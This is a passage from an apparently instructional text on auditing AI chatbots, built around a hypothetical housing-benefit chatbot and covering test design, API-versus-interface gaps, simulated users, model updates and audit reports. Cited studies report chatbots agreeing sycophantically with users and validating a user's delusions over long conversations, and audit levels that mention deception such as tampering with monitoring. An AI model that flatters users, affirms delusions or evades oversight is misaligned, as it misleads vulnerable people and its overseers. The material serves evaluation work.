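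For the matched test, she starts with real messages in non-standard English and has someone rewrite each one in standard English with the same facts. Speakers of the dialect should check that the two versions mean the same. Someone correcting a question's grammar can easily improve the question too, for instance by adding that the income is monthly, and the test would then measure the effect of the added fact as well as the language.

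The second set contains rare cases in which a bad answer does great harm. For example, a resident might have an eviction hearing tomorrow, be hiding from a violent partner, or say that she can't go on. The auditor can collect these cases from complaints, caseworkers and tenants' groups. If one conversation in 500 is such an emergency, a random sample of 400 conversations would contain fewer than one on average, and could easily contain none.

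She must report the two sets separately. If the chatbot answers 96 per cent of 400 ordinary questions correctly and 70 per cent of 100 emergencies, the pooled figure is 90.8 per cent. That figure reflects neither the typical resident's experience nor the danger in an emergency, and she could raise or lower it by changing the mix of questions. The result for ordinary questions supports an estimate for all residents. The emergency result supports one only if she knows how common emergencies are and has chosen typical ones. If one in 500 of 100,000 monthly conversations were an emergency, there would be 200 emergencies a month, and a 30 per cent failure rate would mean about 60 bad answers. If she chose the hardest cases she could find, she should describe the failures without giving a monthly estimate.

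The auditor should try the wording and grading instructions on separate questions, then finalize both sets before the main test. She can publish some examples so outsiders can judge their quality, but she should keep the rest private so the software company cannot correct only the answers she tests. When the company releases a new version, she can send the private questions again to see what changed. She can also send a fresh sample of traffic, because residents may be asking about different things by then.

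## Comparisons of test conditions with what users receive

The quickest way for an auditor to send prompts is through the API, a connection that lets a program put thousands of questions to a model. Residents use the housing-benefit chatbot through a chat window on the city's website, where the city's instructions, document search, safety filters and stored details about the resident can all change the reply. Results from the API apply to residents only if these additions make little difference.

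### The same questions through an API and an interface

From March to May 2026, Stanford researchers Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). They used questions from nine benchmarks, which are standard question sets with a fixed scoring method.

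For each question, their software opened a new chat, waited until every system was ready, and submitted the same text by both routes within seconds. The researchers turned off chat history and memory. They also turned off web search, except in Gemini, where they could only ask the model not to search. They ran every question five times by each route, rotating among 11 accounts created for the study, and graded all the answers the same way.

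Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the interface, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems were more accurate through the API, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points. They were also more consistent, with test-retest agreement of 96.9 per cent through the API and 94.8 per cent through the interface.

| Benchmark | What it tests | API | Interface | Gap in points |
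|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 98.7% | 97.0% | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.9 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% | 1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Resisting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% | 2.9 |
| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a sentence refers to | 93.8% | 88.5% | 5.3 |
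| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% | 2.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | Specialist facts | 49.9% | 46.0% | 3.9 |
| AITA | Avoiding sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user | 79.1% | 67.2% | 11.9 |

The largest gap is on AITA, the benchmark closest to ordinary conversation. Each item is a pair of accounts of a personal quarrel, one with the writer in the right and one with the writer in the wrong. A model fails if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 72.6 per cent of pairs through the API and 44.2 per cent through the interface. The average gap on the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4 points.

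An auditor can't correct an API score by subtracting 3.4 points, because the gap between API and interface scores differs by system and task and sometimes reverses. On the stereotype questions, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.5 per cent through the API and 93.9 per cent through the interface. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 92.8 per cent through the API and 90.8 per cent through the interface, so it ranked above GPT 5.3 Instant in the API test but below it in the interface test.

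Across the nine benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings of the seven systems averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Some of the changes in rank are probably due to chance, since the systems' scores on several benchmarks were only a few points apart. On specialist facts, where API scores ranged from 14 to 63 per cent, the correlation was 0.96. A city choosing between two suppliers should therefore give little weight to a one-point difference in their API scores, but a 30-point difference would probably hold for residents too.

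### Attempts to make the API behave like the interface

The auditor could keep the speed of the API if she could make it behave like the interface. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding system prompts, the hidden instructions a provider puts before each conversation, to API requests for five of the systems. They used approximate copies of the prompts that circulate publicly. Test-retest agreement fell from 97.2 to 95.4 per cent, close to the interface's 94.8.

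Adding the prompts to the API did not close the accuracy gap with the interface. The researchers report that the average gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Averaging their detailed results gives smaller figures, 3.8 and 4.2 points, but supports the same conclusion. The prompts changed accuracy, but sometimes too much or in the wrong direction. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.2 per cent through the API and 68.1 per cent through the interface, and adding the prompt raised the API score to 88.0. For Gemini 3 Flash Fast, the prompt lowered the API score from 85.8 to 55.9 per cent, well below the interface's 66.8.

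Other settings helped even less. In tests of four models on two benchmarks, varying the randomness of word choice did not significantly change accuracy in any of the eight combinations. Changing how much the models reasoned before answering made a significant difference in only one of eight.

The main limitation is that nobody outside the companies knows exactly which model is behind an interface. The researchers matched products to API models by name and documentation, but a provider could serve a different version on its website, so some of the gap may come from the model itself instead of the software around it. The copied prompts may also have been incomplete or out of date. The test questions were mostly exam questions, and the researchers used one type of subscription per provider.

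An auditor can measure the gap between test conditions and what residents receive without knowing its cause. She needs to know the cause later, to decide whether the city or the software company should fix the problem. For the housing chatbot, she could send 200 of her questions through both the API and the city's website at the same time and compare the two answers to each question. If they agree closely enough to meet her criterion, she can send the remaining questions through the API.

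Otherwise the auditor has to test through the website, which is slow. The Stanford team limited itself to 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, 3,000 trials take two and a half days. Providers' terms may also forbid automated use of an interface, so an outside auditor may need permission.

An auditor cannot certify a system only by querying it from outside if the operator treats the auditor differently from users. This limit is consistent with the analysis in *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026).

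### What changes in real users' accounts

The API comparison used new accounts with personalisation turned off, but a resident's account may hold months of earlier conversations. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, split equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. (Ho and Koyejo also worked on the API comparison, but its lead author is a different Wang.) Each participant logged in, pasted the same 13 questions into the chatbot and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers sent the same questions repeatedly through the API to the models the participants were using, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

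Nine questions were requests to recommend things such as films, restaurants or companies. On all nine, the answers were more varied in users' accounts than through the API. When asked to recommend five companies, the models included Tesla in 93 per cent of answers through the API and 35 per cent in users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91 and 37 per cent.

Variety is a fault when a question has one right answer, though it may be what people want from recommendations. Two of the 13 questions were about medicine. On one of them, all four answer options appeared in users' accounts, including some that never appeared through the API. The researchers had picked questions whose answers varied even through the API, so the result shows that such errors can happen but not how often.

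Personalisation is a likely cause of the variety, but the study doesn't isolate it. The users' accounts also differed from the API in their hidden instructions and filters, and the API comparison found differences even with personalisation off. The two models are several generations old. To test personalisation more directly, the housing auditor could recruit 60 residents and have each ask the same questions twice through the website, once logged in and once logged out, in random order. If eligibility advice differs more often between logged-in and logged-out attempts than between two logged-out attempts, the account is affecting it.

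### Conversations that go on for 20 turns

Single questions can't show how a chatbot's behaviour changes during a conversation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to a user who is drifting into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. They wrote only the user's opening message. Another AI model, Kimi K2, wrote the rest of the user's part, playing a trusting person who could be led into delusions.

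The researchers used 14 opening messages. In one, the user has slept for two hours and believes that lifts are stopping at the floors they think of. The researchers ran each opening with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the interface and the API, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants pasted every message into the interface by hand. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as contradicting the user or suggesting outside help. Each instance counted for one to three points, depending on its strength.

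ChatGPT-4o averaged 12.7 points of harmful behaviour per turn through the API and 7.4 through the interface, so an audit through the API would have made the product look worse than it was. ChatGPT-5 averaged 5.1 points of helpful behaviour through the API and 3.2 through the interface, so the API made that product look better. Each condition had only 14 conversations. The difference for ChatGPT-4o is still fairly clear, but the opposite difference for ChatGPT-5 could be chance. The graders also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 between their scores for harmful and helpful behaviour.

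In the interface, the two versions suggested outside help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. ChatGPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning, peaking at the fourth turn, while ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly as the conversation went on. A five-turn test would have favoured ChatGPT-4o, even though a user who is getting worse needs help more at the end. One assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o had recommended professional help in the first five turns of a conversation and then, from about the seventh, "started to escalate rapidly".

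The housing auditor should likewise test some long exchanges. A resident might mention in her second message that she sublets a room and ask in her tenth how much she will receive. The auditor can check whether the chatbot still takes the room into account. The auditor can also mention an emergency, such as an eviction hearing the next day, at the start of some conversations and late in others.

### Substitutes for real users

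Recruiting people for such tests is expensive, and participants tire. In the study of real accounts, the researchers asked only 13 questions because people dropped out of longer surveys. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that recruited users behave realistically, but researchers can't choose or fully observe their histories. They add that accounts run by researchers are easier to control, but scripted ones tend to be predictable.

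A third option is for residents to give the auditor their past conversations, which contain real wording and follow-up questions. But donors choose what to share. Someone who asked about undeclared income will probably keep that conversation private, so the donated set is likely to contain fewer awkward cases than the city's logs.

Donated conversations also contain an older chatbot's replies. If the auditor sends a resident's second message to the new version, that message may answer a question the new version never asked. She can instead supply the conversation up to a certain point and grade only the next reply, but then she cannot see how the resident would have responded to it.

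Logged conversations can also substitute for a user's own history. In the study of real accounts, Wang and colleagues placed conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT logs, before 514 exam questions. On 23 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with ten such histories that had not appeared in ten runs without a history. A second batch of runs without a history would also have produced some new answers by chance, so the histories don't explain all of them. On the recommendation questions, answers with logged histories were still less varied than real users' answers. When the researchers instead gave the models a short description of an invented user, the answers tended to be more varied than real users'. Both methods revealed variation that the plain API runs had missed.

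Accounts run by researchers are best for isolating a cause. Morosini and colleagues created 1,120 accounts on the social network X and ran them for 24 days after the 2024 US election. Each account had one of 14 invented personas, which an AI model followed in choosing which posts to like and which authors to follow. Some accounts with the same persona differed only in the age, gender or location visible to X.

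On average, these details had little effect on what the accounts saw, but they sometimes affected individual personas, in different directions. There were about twice as many statistically significant effects as chance would produce, so perhaps half of them are false alarms. The experiment tested a feed of posts, and a chatbot may react differently. The housing auditor could use the same design to test whether a date of birth in an account changes the advice when the resident types the same things. As with the pooled hiring data, she should look at groups such as pensioners and students separately.

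AI-simulated users can hold long conversations cheaply, but they have their own biases. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models with simulated users who had different personalities and needs. In the financial-advice tests, giving the simulated client a personality raised the model's average score by about 2 points compared with a neutral client. This increase does not by itself show that the models gave better advice to clients with a personality.

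The gain came mainly from longer conversations. Neutral clients stopped after the first reply 60 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for clients with a personality. A model earned most of its points for mentioning something in any reply, so each extra reply gave it another chance to score. In the researchers' breakdown, these points added 2.0, points for the final recommendation added 0.2, and penalties took away 0.3, for a net gain of 1.9 points.

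In customer service, seven of eight personalities lowered the rate at which the model completed tasks correctly. The rate fell by 7.5 percentage points when customers asked for the reason behind a decision, partly because some models then passed the case to a manager unnecessarily. Residents often want to know why the office has refused them, so the housing auditor should include such questions.

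The scoring method determines whether a talkative simulated user makes a system look better or worse. To limit this bias, the auditor can grade the advice a resident has at the end of the conversation instead of giving credit for anything the chatbot mentioned along the way. She should also report the number of turns alongside each score.

The instructions given to a simulated user can cause similar problems. Kimi K2, playing the user, was instructed never to end the conversation, whereas a real person might leave after two bad answers. In one exchange, the simulated user kept typing while reporting that it was in an ambulance and then at the hospital, and ChatGPT-5 went along with it. A simulated user may also volunteer more information than a real one would. In the health tests by Deng and colleagues, all 20 models covered more of the questions a doctor should ask when the simulated patient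 was informed and forthcoming than when it was a private, hurried novice.

The researchers used another AI model to check whether the simulated users stuck to their roles and facts. Outside the health tests, which they checked differently, an average of 95.7 per cent of conversations passed. They acknowledge that these checks do not show that the simulated users behave like people. Before relying on simulated residents, the housing auditor should compare them with the city's logs. If real residents typically send three messages and simulated ones send nine, or if simulated residents always state their income without being asked, she needs to change the instructions and run the test again.

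Simulated users may be most useful for finding faults that the auditor can then confirm with people. In the finance tests, two kinds of simulated client challenged the model's advice without offering new facts. With these clients, the models lost 14.9 per cent of the points they had already earned for correct final positions, compared with 5.9 per cent with the other four standard personalities. A resident who doubts a correct answer might also persuade the housing chatbot to abandon it, and the auditor can check this with a few real residents.

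### Agents that remember the user

Newer products can search the web, open documents and remember facts about the user from earlier conversations. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested whether such a memory changes the sources that an AI agent cites. Hagar asked six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model saw the same ten search results, including one article with a false or conspiratorial claim. The agent's memory was either empty or contained one of nine short notes, such as a note that the user likes a particular publisher. Hagar ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials.

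Naming a publisher in the note raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user was a Republican shifted the first three citations to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. A note about a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the effects seem to depend on the notes' content.

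Another note described a user who distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the election. It raised citations of the misleading articles by 6.3 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the articles in 54 per cent of answers with the note and 24 per cent without it, which was the only statistically significant increase. The three OpenAI models never cited them. Citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it, and because the note combined two facts about the user, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

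Hagar used open-source software in which he controlled the memory, instructions and search results. Commercial products may behave differently, and their memories build up over many conversations. But his control over these inputs made the cause clear, which was not possible in the study of real accounts.

If the city gives its chatbot a memory, the auditor could use the same design. She would ask the same eligibility question with an empty memory, with a note that the resident distrusts the council, and with an irrelevant note, keeping the available documents the same. The chatbot should cite the current benefit rules in all three cases. The auditor should also check whether residents can see and correct these notes, since an old note about a partner who has moved out could make later answers wrong.

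### How updates date a finding

A chatbot's behaviour can change much faster than outcomes in stored records, which can drift over years. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results with August results for the same 14 openings. In August, ChatGPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the proportions had roughly reversed, although the API name was the same. The August results came from an earlier benchmarking project, so differences in procedure may have contributed. But ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a real change in ChatGPT-5 is the more likely explanation.

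According to OpenAI's documentation, the name of this API option referred to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT was using at the time, so the model behind it could change. Some API names include a date, and an auditor should prefer these when she wants to repeat a test on the same model. Hagar's software records both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported. The housing auditor should record both as well, along with the date, the route, the login state, and the versions of the city's instructions and documents.

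She can then set separate expiry conditions for each finding. A new model version calls the accuracy results into question but doesn't affect whether the city deletes its logs on time. The table gives possible conditions for the housing chatbot. The six-month limit is invented, and the auditor would have to justify it by how often the supplier makes changes and how much harm an unnoticed change could do.

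| Change | Findings that expire | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier installs a new model version | Accuracy, differences between groups, consistency, handling of emergencies | The ordinary and emergency questions, through the website |
| The city edits the chatbot's instructions | Findings on the behaviour that the edit could affect, and on emergencies | The emergency questions and a sample of the rest |
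| The benefit rules or documents change | Accuracy and citations on those topics | The affected questions, after specialists update the correct answers |
| The city adds accounts or memory | Any claim that the results hold for logged-in residents | Matched questions with and without stored facts |
| Six months pass without a known change | All findings about the chatbot's replies | A smaller sample, and the full test if results differ |

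The conditions work only if the auditor learns of the changes. The city's contract should require the supplier to announce new versions before installing them. Because a supplier may still change something without notice, the city could also send 100 private questions with known answers through the website every week.

Suppose the chatbot normally answers 95 of these correctly, and the city calls for a new audit if it gets 12 or more wrong. If accuracy fell to 85 per cent, one week's test would detect it about five times in six. If nothing changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be at most about 20 per cent. A small decline could still go unnoticed, which is one reason to keep the six-month limit.

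Findings of failure also go out of date. If the auditor found in March that the chatbot gave poor advice to students, and the supplier replaced the model in May, neither she nor the city can say whether the update fixed the problem until someone has repeated the test. Until then, the city should treat the fault as unresolved and send students' questions to a clerk.

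## What audit reports contain and what they should cover

Most people can judge an audit only by its report. A tenants' association that reads the report on the housing-benefit chatbot can't rerun the tests, so it needs to know what the auditor tested, how she tested it, what access she had and who paid her. Published reports tend to cover what was tested and how reasonably well, but they cover the auditor's access and funding badly.

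### What evaluation reports leave out

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, read 25 papers on AI evaluation to list what a report should contain. They then compared 20 published evaluation reports and 21 governance frameworks with that list, and interviewed ten experts. The list requires authors to justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations. It also requires them to report six specific items: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Integrity covers how the auditors were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest.

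The researchers scored each report 0 for no information on an item, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive information. The reports averaged 1.25 for scope and 1.15 for methods, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Just three reports had any information on integrity, and it mostly concerned contracts with people who had supplied human results for comparison, not with the auditing team. None of the 20 reports named the changes that would make its results obsolete.

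These scores measure how thorough the reports were, not how good the evaluations were. An auditor who stated that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for review. All 20 reports were about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so the averages are only indirect evidence about ethics audits of applications. Thirteen came from the models' own developers, and few readers would expect a company's technical paper to explain how it chose its auditors. But the seven from outside evaluators, including the research group METR and government AI safety institutes, all scored 0 on integrity too.

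One interviewee said that authors leave such details out because they lack time or think the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work. Others said that people in the field judge evaluators by reputation. That may work among specialists who know one another, but a tenants' association doesn't know those reputations. Of the 21 governance frameworks, only eight call for disclosures about integrity and only two for disclosures about access.

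### Reports on systems in use

The New York bias audits cover hiring tools that employers use, but many of the reports lack basic facts. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86 per cent of the audits, or the job role in 62 per cent. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios between 2023 and 2024 reflected a change in the tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all posted results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. The law allows employers to pool data, but a JetBlue applicant could easily mistake the figures for evidence about JetBlue.

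The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. These are legal audits, but they also examine systems in use. Nineteen companies published the first round of reports at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises gaps in what the auditors covered and their apparent reluctance to interpret the law or assess systemic risks, especially those from recommender systems. It also welcomes some disclosures, including the benchmarks that platforms had set for their own compliance. Publishing these benchmarks allows outsiders to object if they are too lax. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined how selected reports dealt with the profiling of minors, the transparency of recommender systems and advertising based on sensitive data. They note that little is known about how well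 such audits ensure compliance.

### Two specifications for a report

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard structure for audits of the companies that build frontier models. The auditor describes the scope and explains any exclusions, states conclusions with the reasoning behind each and any reservations, and makes recommendations. Another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to reproduce the main steps.

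The report must also state an assurance level, meaning how much confidence the auditor has in the conclusions. The proposal has four levels:

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing one system, mostly through an API, with heavy reliance on the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
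| 2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to internals, staff interviews and repeats of some of the company's own tests | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years of continuous monitoring with full access to models and records | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous verification designed to catch deliberate deception, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

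In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level achievable, the second a near-term goal, and the other two not yet feasible. They estimated very roughly that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second.

These levels concern the safety and security of an entire company, so the auditor of the housing chatbot could not simply adopt them. She could, however, adopt the idea of telling readers how far each conclusion depends on somebody's word. She should give an assurance level for each conclusion rather than one for the whole report, because the evidence may be much stronger for some conclusions than for others. For example, she may have searched the city's log database herself, which strongly supports her finding on deletion, but have only a letter from the software company to support her statement that it does not train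 its model on residents' conversations.

The other specification, a student exercise, is closer to an ethics audit of an application. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, ask students to audit a deployed system, such as a lending platform or a welfare system, in two to three weeks. Their report of 3,000 to 5,000 words contains an executive summary, the system and scope, the method, findings by dimension (such as fairness or oversight), risks rated critical, major or minor, and prioritised recommendations.

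Before writing, the students trace how a prediction becomes a recommendation, then a decision, then an action, and name who is accountable at each stage. In the housing office, the chatbot's summary is a recommendation, the clerk who accepts it makes a decision, and the office acts by paying or refusing the claim. This exercise would keep an auditor from describing only the software.

The textbook's outline has no separate section for the auditors' payment, the operator's reply or expiry conditions, which is understandable for a classroom exercise because nobody has hired the students. Brundage and colleagues cover all three elsewhere in their proposal, but they organise the report around risks from a company and do not ask for a description of the people a particular application affects. An ethics audit needs that description as well as the other three items.

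### A full report, part by part

The following template combines the two specifications with the items that Staufer and colleagues found missing.

| Part | What it contains for the housing chatbot | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The main findings, their severity and how certain they are, on one page, with advice for residents | Councillors and residents may read nothing else |
| System, version and dates | The model version, the city's instructions and documents, how clerks use the summaries, and the test dates | The results apply only to this arrangement at this time |
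| People affected | Residents who use the chatbot, those it discourages, and claimants whose summaries clerks read | Some of these people never use the chatbot themselves |
| Principles and criteria | The city's principles, the audit questions, each limit, and who set it and when | Readers can check that nobody moved a limit after seeing the results |
| Auditors, payment and access | The auditors' expertise, who chose and paid them, their ties to the city or supplier, and any refusal of access | Readers can judge what pressure the auditors were under and what they could see |
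| Methods | The tests, records and interviews, in enough detail for someone else to repeat them | Readers can look for errors in the work |
| Findings by principle | Each result, beside its criterion | Readers can find the promise they care about |
| Severity | A rating of critical, major or minor for each failure, with its reasons | The city has to decide what to repair first |
| Limits and matters not examined | Groups, languages and uses outside the tests, with the reason for each omission | Readers might otherwise take silence for a clean result |
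| Recommendations | An action, a responsible person, a deadline and a way to check completion | Somebody can be held to each repair |
| Operator's reply | The city's and the supplier's objections, with the auditor's response | Readers can compare both accounts of a dispute |
| Expiry conditions | The changes that invalidate each finding | The city can't cite old results for a new model |

Existing reports neglect the part on auditors and payment most, and a recent case shows why it matters. FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X under the Digital Services Act, was more critical than other platforms' auditors. Some of its unfavourable findings concerned duties that the European Commission was already investigating. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X then hired another firm, BDO, instead of working towards FTI's recommendations.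 The timing does not prove that X changed firms because of the criticism, and BDO may be just as rigorous. But readers of the next report should know that X had a previous auditor, what that auditor concluded and what reason X gave for the change.

A fixed fee does not remove this pressure. Brundage and colleagues want payment to be independent of the result, but warn that an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees is considered a possible threat to the auditor's independence. The auditor of the housing chatbot could report her fee, the share of her income from the city or the software company, and any contract clause that restricts what she can publish.

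The auditor should rate severity separately from certainty. A possible leak of the addresses of people hiding from violent partners is critical even if she has seen only one suspicious reply, while a broken footnote link is minor even if she is certain of it. If she merged severity and certainty into a single "risk" rating, both problems might come out as medium, and the city would not know that the leak needs urgent investigation and the link only a quick repair.

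The part on limits has to distinguish what the auditor chose not to examine from what she was not allowed to examine. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. For an ethics audit, this seems right for accountability but too strong for other principles. If the city will not let the auditor observe its clerks, she can report the refusal as a failure of accountability. But she cannot infer from the refusal how often clerks catch errors, so she should mark human oversight as "not examined" and explain why.

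Recommendations also need to be specific, because nobody can complete one that only says "strengthen human oversight". Darapaneni and colleagues list several measures against automation bias, such as having people form their own judgement before they see the machine's, and checking a sample of cases in which they agreed with it. The auditor could turn these into a recommendation that, from 1 September, clerks enter a claimant's income from the original documents before the summary appears, and that the benefits manager checks 50 agreed cases a month. The manager would also have to give clerks enough time. Otherwise, as the textbook warns, the city would be setting them up to take the blame for a system they cannot control. Platforms audited under the Digital Services Act publish a separate report on how they carried out the auditor's recommendations, and the city could do the same after six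 months.

The city and the supplier should see a draft and have a fixed period, perhaps 15 working days, to point out factual errors and add evidence. The auditor then decides what to change and publishes their remaining objections alongside her answers. Without a deadline, a city that dislikes a report could delay it indefinitely by not replying.

### Recording how a variable system was tested

For a paper form, "we checked the form" is nearly a complete description of the method. For a chatbot, two auditors could follow the same general method and get different results because one was logged in. The methods part of the housing report therefore needs these details:

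- Access route: the city's public website, not the API.
- Account settings: logged out, with no stored history.
- Prompt set: 200 eligibility questions based on real conversations, each in standard and non-standard English. The auditor publishes 20 examples and keeps the rest private for future tests.
- Repeats: five for each version of each question, always in a new conversation, for 2,000 replies in all.
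- Intervals: 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the 200 questions and not from the 2,000 replies.
- Worst cases: the result for each of ten topics, beside the average.
- Untested inputs: other languages, dictated questions, photographs of letters and conversations longer than one question.

Some results are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that compare several methods for making a model fairer and recommend one. He used American survey data to predict outcomes such as income and employment. When he hid some people's race and sex from the methods, the recommendation changed in 37.3 per cent of comparisons. When he kept all the data and reran the audit with a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), it changed in 53.8 per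 cent. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. But a reader who saw only the first figure might blame the missing data for instability that the audit already had.

Tomar's results also show why an auditor should report each group's score as well as the gap. One method, which sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalise error rates, narrowed the gap between combined race and sex groups by 8.7 percentage points. It also reduced accuracy by 13.3 points, both for the whole population and for whichever group had the lowest accuracy. Similarly, the housing chatbot could close its 7-point gap if its answers in standard English became as bad as its answers in non-standard English, and a report with only the gap would show this as an improvement.

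Tomar proposes nine items that every fairness audit should disclose, including the result of such a rerun, the lowest accuracy in any group, and how often the identity of the worst-off group changes. Most require only figures that the auditor already has or can get from one more run. He has not yet tested whether the list helps regulators and its other intended readers.

When an audit compares several groups or topics, the lowest score is low partly by chance. Suppose a chatbot answers 87 per cent of questions correctly on each of ten topics, and the auditor asks 20 independent questions per topic. The lowest score will average about 75 per cent, even though the chatbot is equally accurate on every topic. The auditor should still report the lowest score, because it may reflect a real weakness, but she should also state how many topics she compared and retest the weakest one with new questions.

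### A model finding

The auditor could write up the controlled test of standard and non-standard English as follows. Details that were not in the earlier example are also invented.

> Finding 3: The chatbot's eligibility advice is unreliable for residents who write in non-standard English. Between 8 and 19 June 2026, the auditor sent 200 eligibility questions, each in standard and non-standard English, five times through the city's website without logging in. The supplier gave the model version as 4.2. Benefit specialists graded the replies against the council's rules and marked 94 per cent correct for standard English and 87 per cent for non-standard English. The gap is 7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 12. This interval includes the city's limit of 3 points, so the test establishes neither a breach of the fairness criterion nor compliance with it. The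 result for non-standard English, with an interval from 82 to 92 per cent, fails the city's reliability criterion of at least 95 per cent correct answers. Lodgers was the worst of the ten topics, with 55 per cent correct in non-standard English and 80 per cent in standard English, but these figures are based on only 20 questions. The auditor traced 60 wrong replies to non-standard questions and found that the document search had returned the wrong passage in 41 of them. She rates the finding as major because a resident who wrongly learns that she does not qualify may never claim. If 10,000 residents a year each ask one such question in non-standard English, about 1,300 will get a wrong answer (between 800 and 1,800), though the auditor does not know how many would act on it. She did not test other languages, dictated questions, longer conversations or residents who are logged in. The city's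 digital services manager should send questions about lodgers to a clerk from 1 July and have the document search corrected by 31 August. The auditor should test the corrected chatbot with 600 new questions by 30 September. The city accepts the reliability finding and the deadlines. It disputed the grading of 12 replies, and the specialists changed two of these grades, which the figures above reflect. This finding expires on 19 December 2026, or earlier if the supplier installs a new model version or the city changes the instructions, the document search or the benefit rules.

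The heading states both conclusions because many readers will read nothing else. The auditor gives the uncertain result its own sentence and does not soften the certain one. She also reports the gap separately from its cause. The search log explains most of the errors she traced, but she did not trace all 130, so she does not claim that the search caused the whole gap.

The retest is larger because the first test was too small to show that the chatbot met the 3-point limit. With 200 questions and the same spread of results, the margin of error is about 5 points, so even a measured gap of zero would have been inconclusive. With 600 questions, the margin falls to about 2.8 points. The auditor should acknowledge the first test's weakness in the part on limitations. The retest will apply to the corrected chatbot, so nobody will know for certain whether the June version breached the limit.

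### The same result, badly written

A careless or anxious auditor could describe the same test like this:

> We reviewed 2,000 chatbot interactions and found overall accuracy of 90.5 per cent. Minor differences between user groups were not significant. The city is committed to fairness and will continue to monitor performance. The chatbot passed the audit.

The figures are accurate, since specialists marked 1,810 of the 2,000 replies as correct. But the auditor has combined the two groups, which hides the 87 per cent result for one of them, and has left out the city's requirement of 95 per cent. The "2,000 interactions" were repeats of 200 questions in two versions. Readers cannot tell which model she tested or when, and the report does not assign anyone an action or a deadline.

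The sentence about significance is wrong. The interval from 2 to 12 points does not include zero, so the test gives good evidence that the chatbot serves the second group worse. It does not establish whether the gap exceeds 3 points. The auditor has misreported the failure to establish a breach of the city's limit as a finding that there is no real difference.

A campaign group could make the opposite mistake with a press release headed "Audit proves chatbot broke fairness promise". The group would have a strong case about reliability and could fairly argue that a limit of 3 points is too generous. But the evidence would not support the headline, and the city could use that error to dismiss the group's other arguments.

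### One score or separate findings

City councillors may well ask for a single score because it fits in a headline and they could use it to compare the chatbot with last year's version or another city's. An organisation with 200 AI systems also needs some way to decide which reports to read first.

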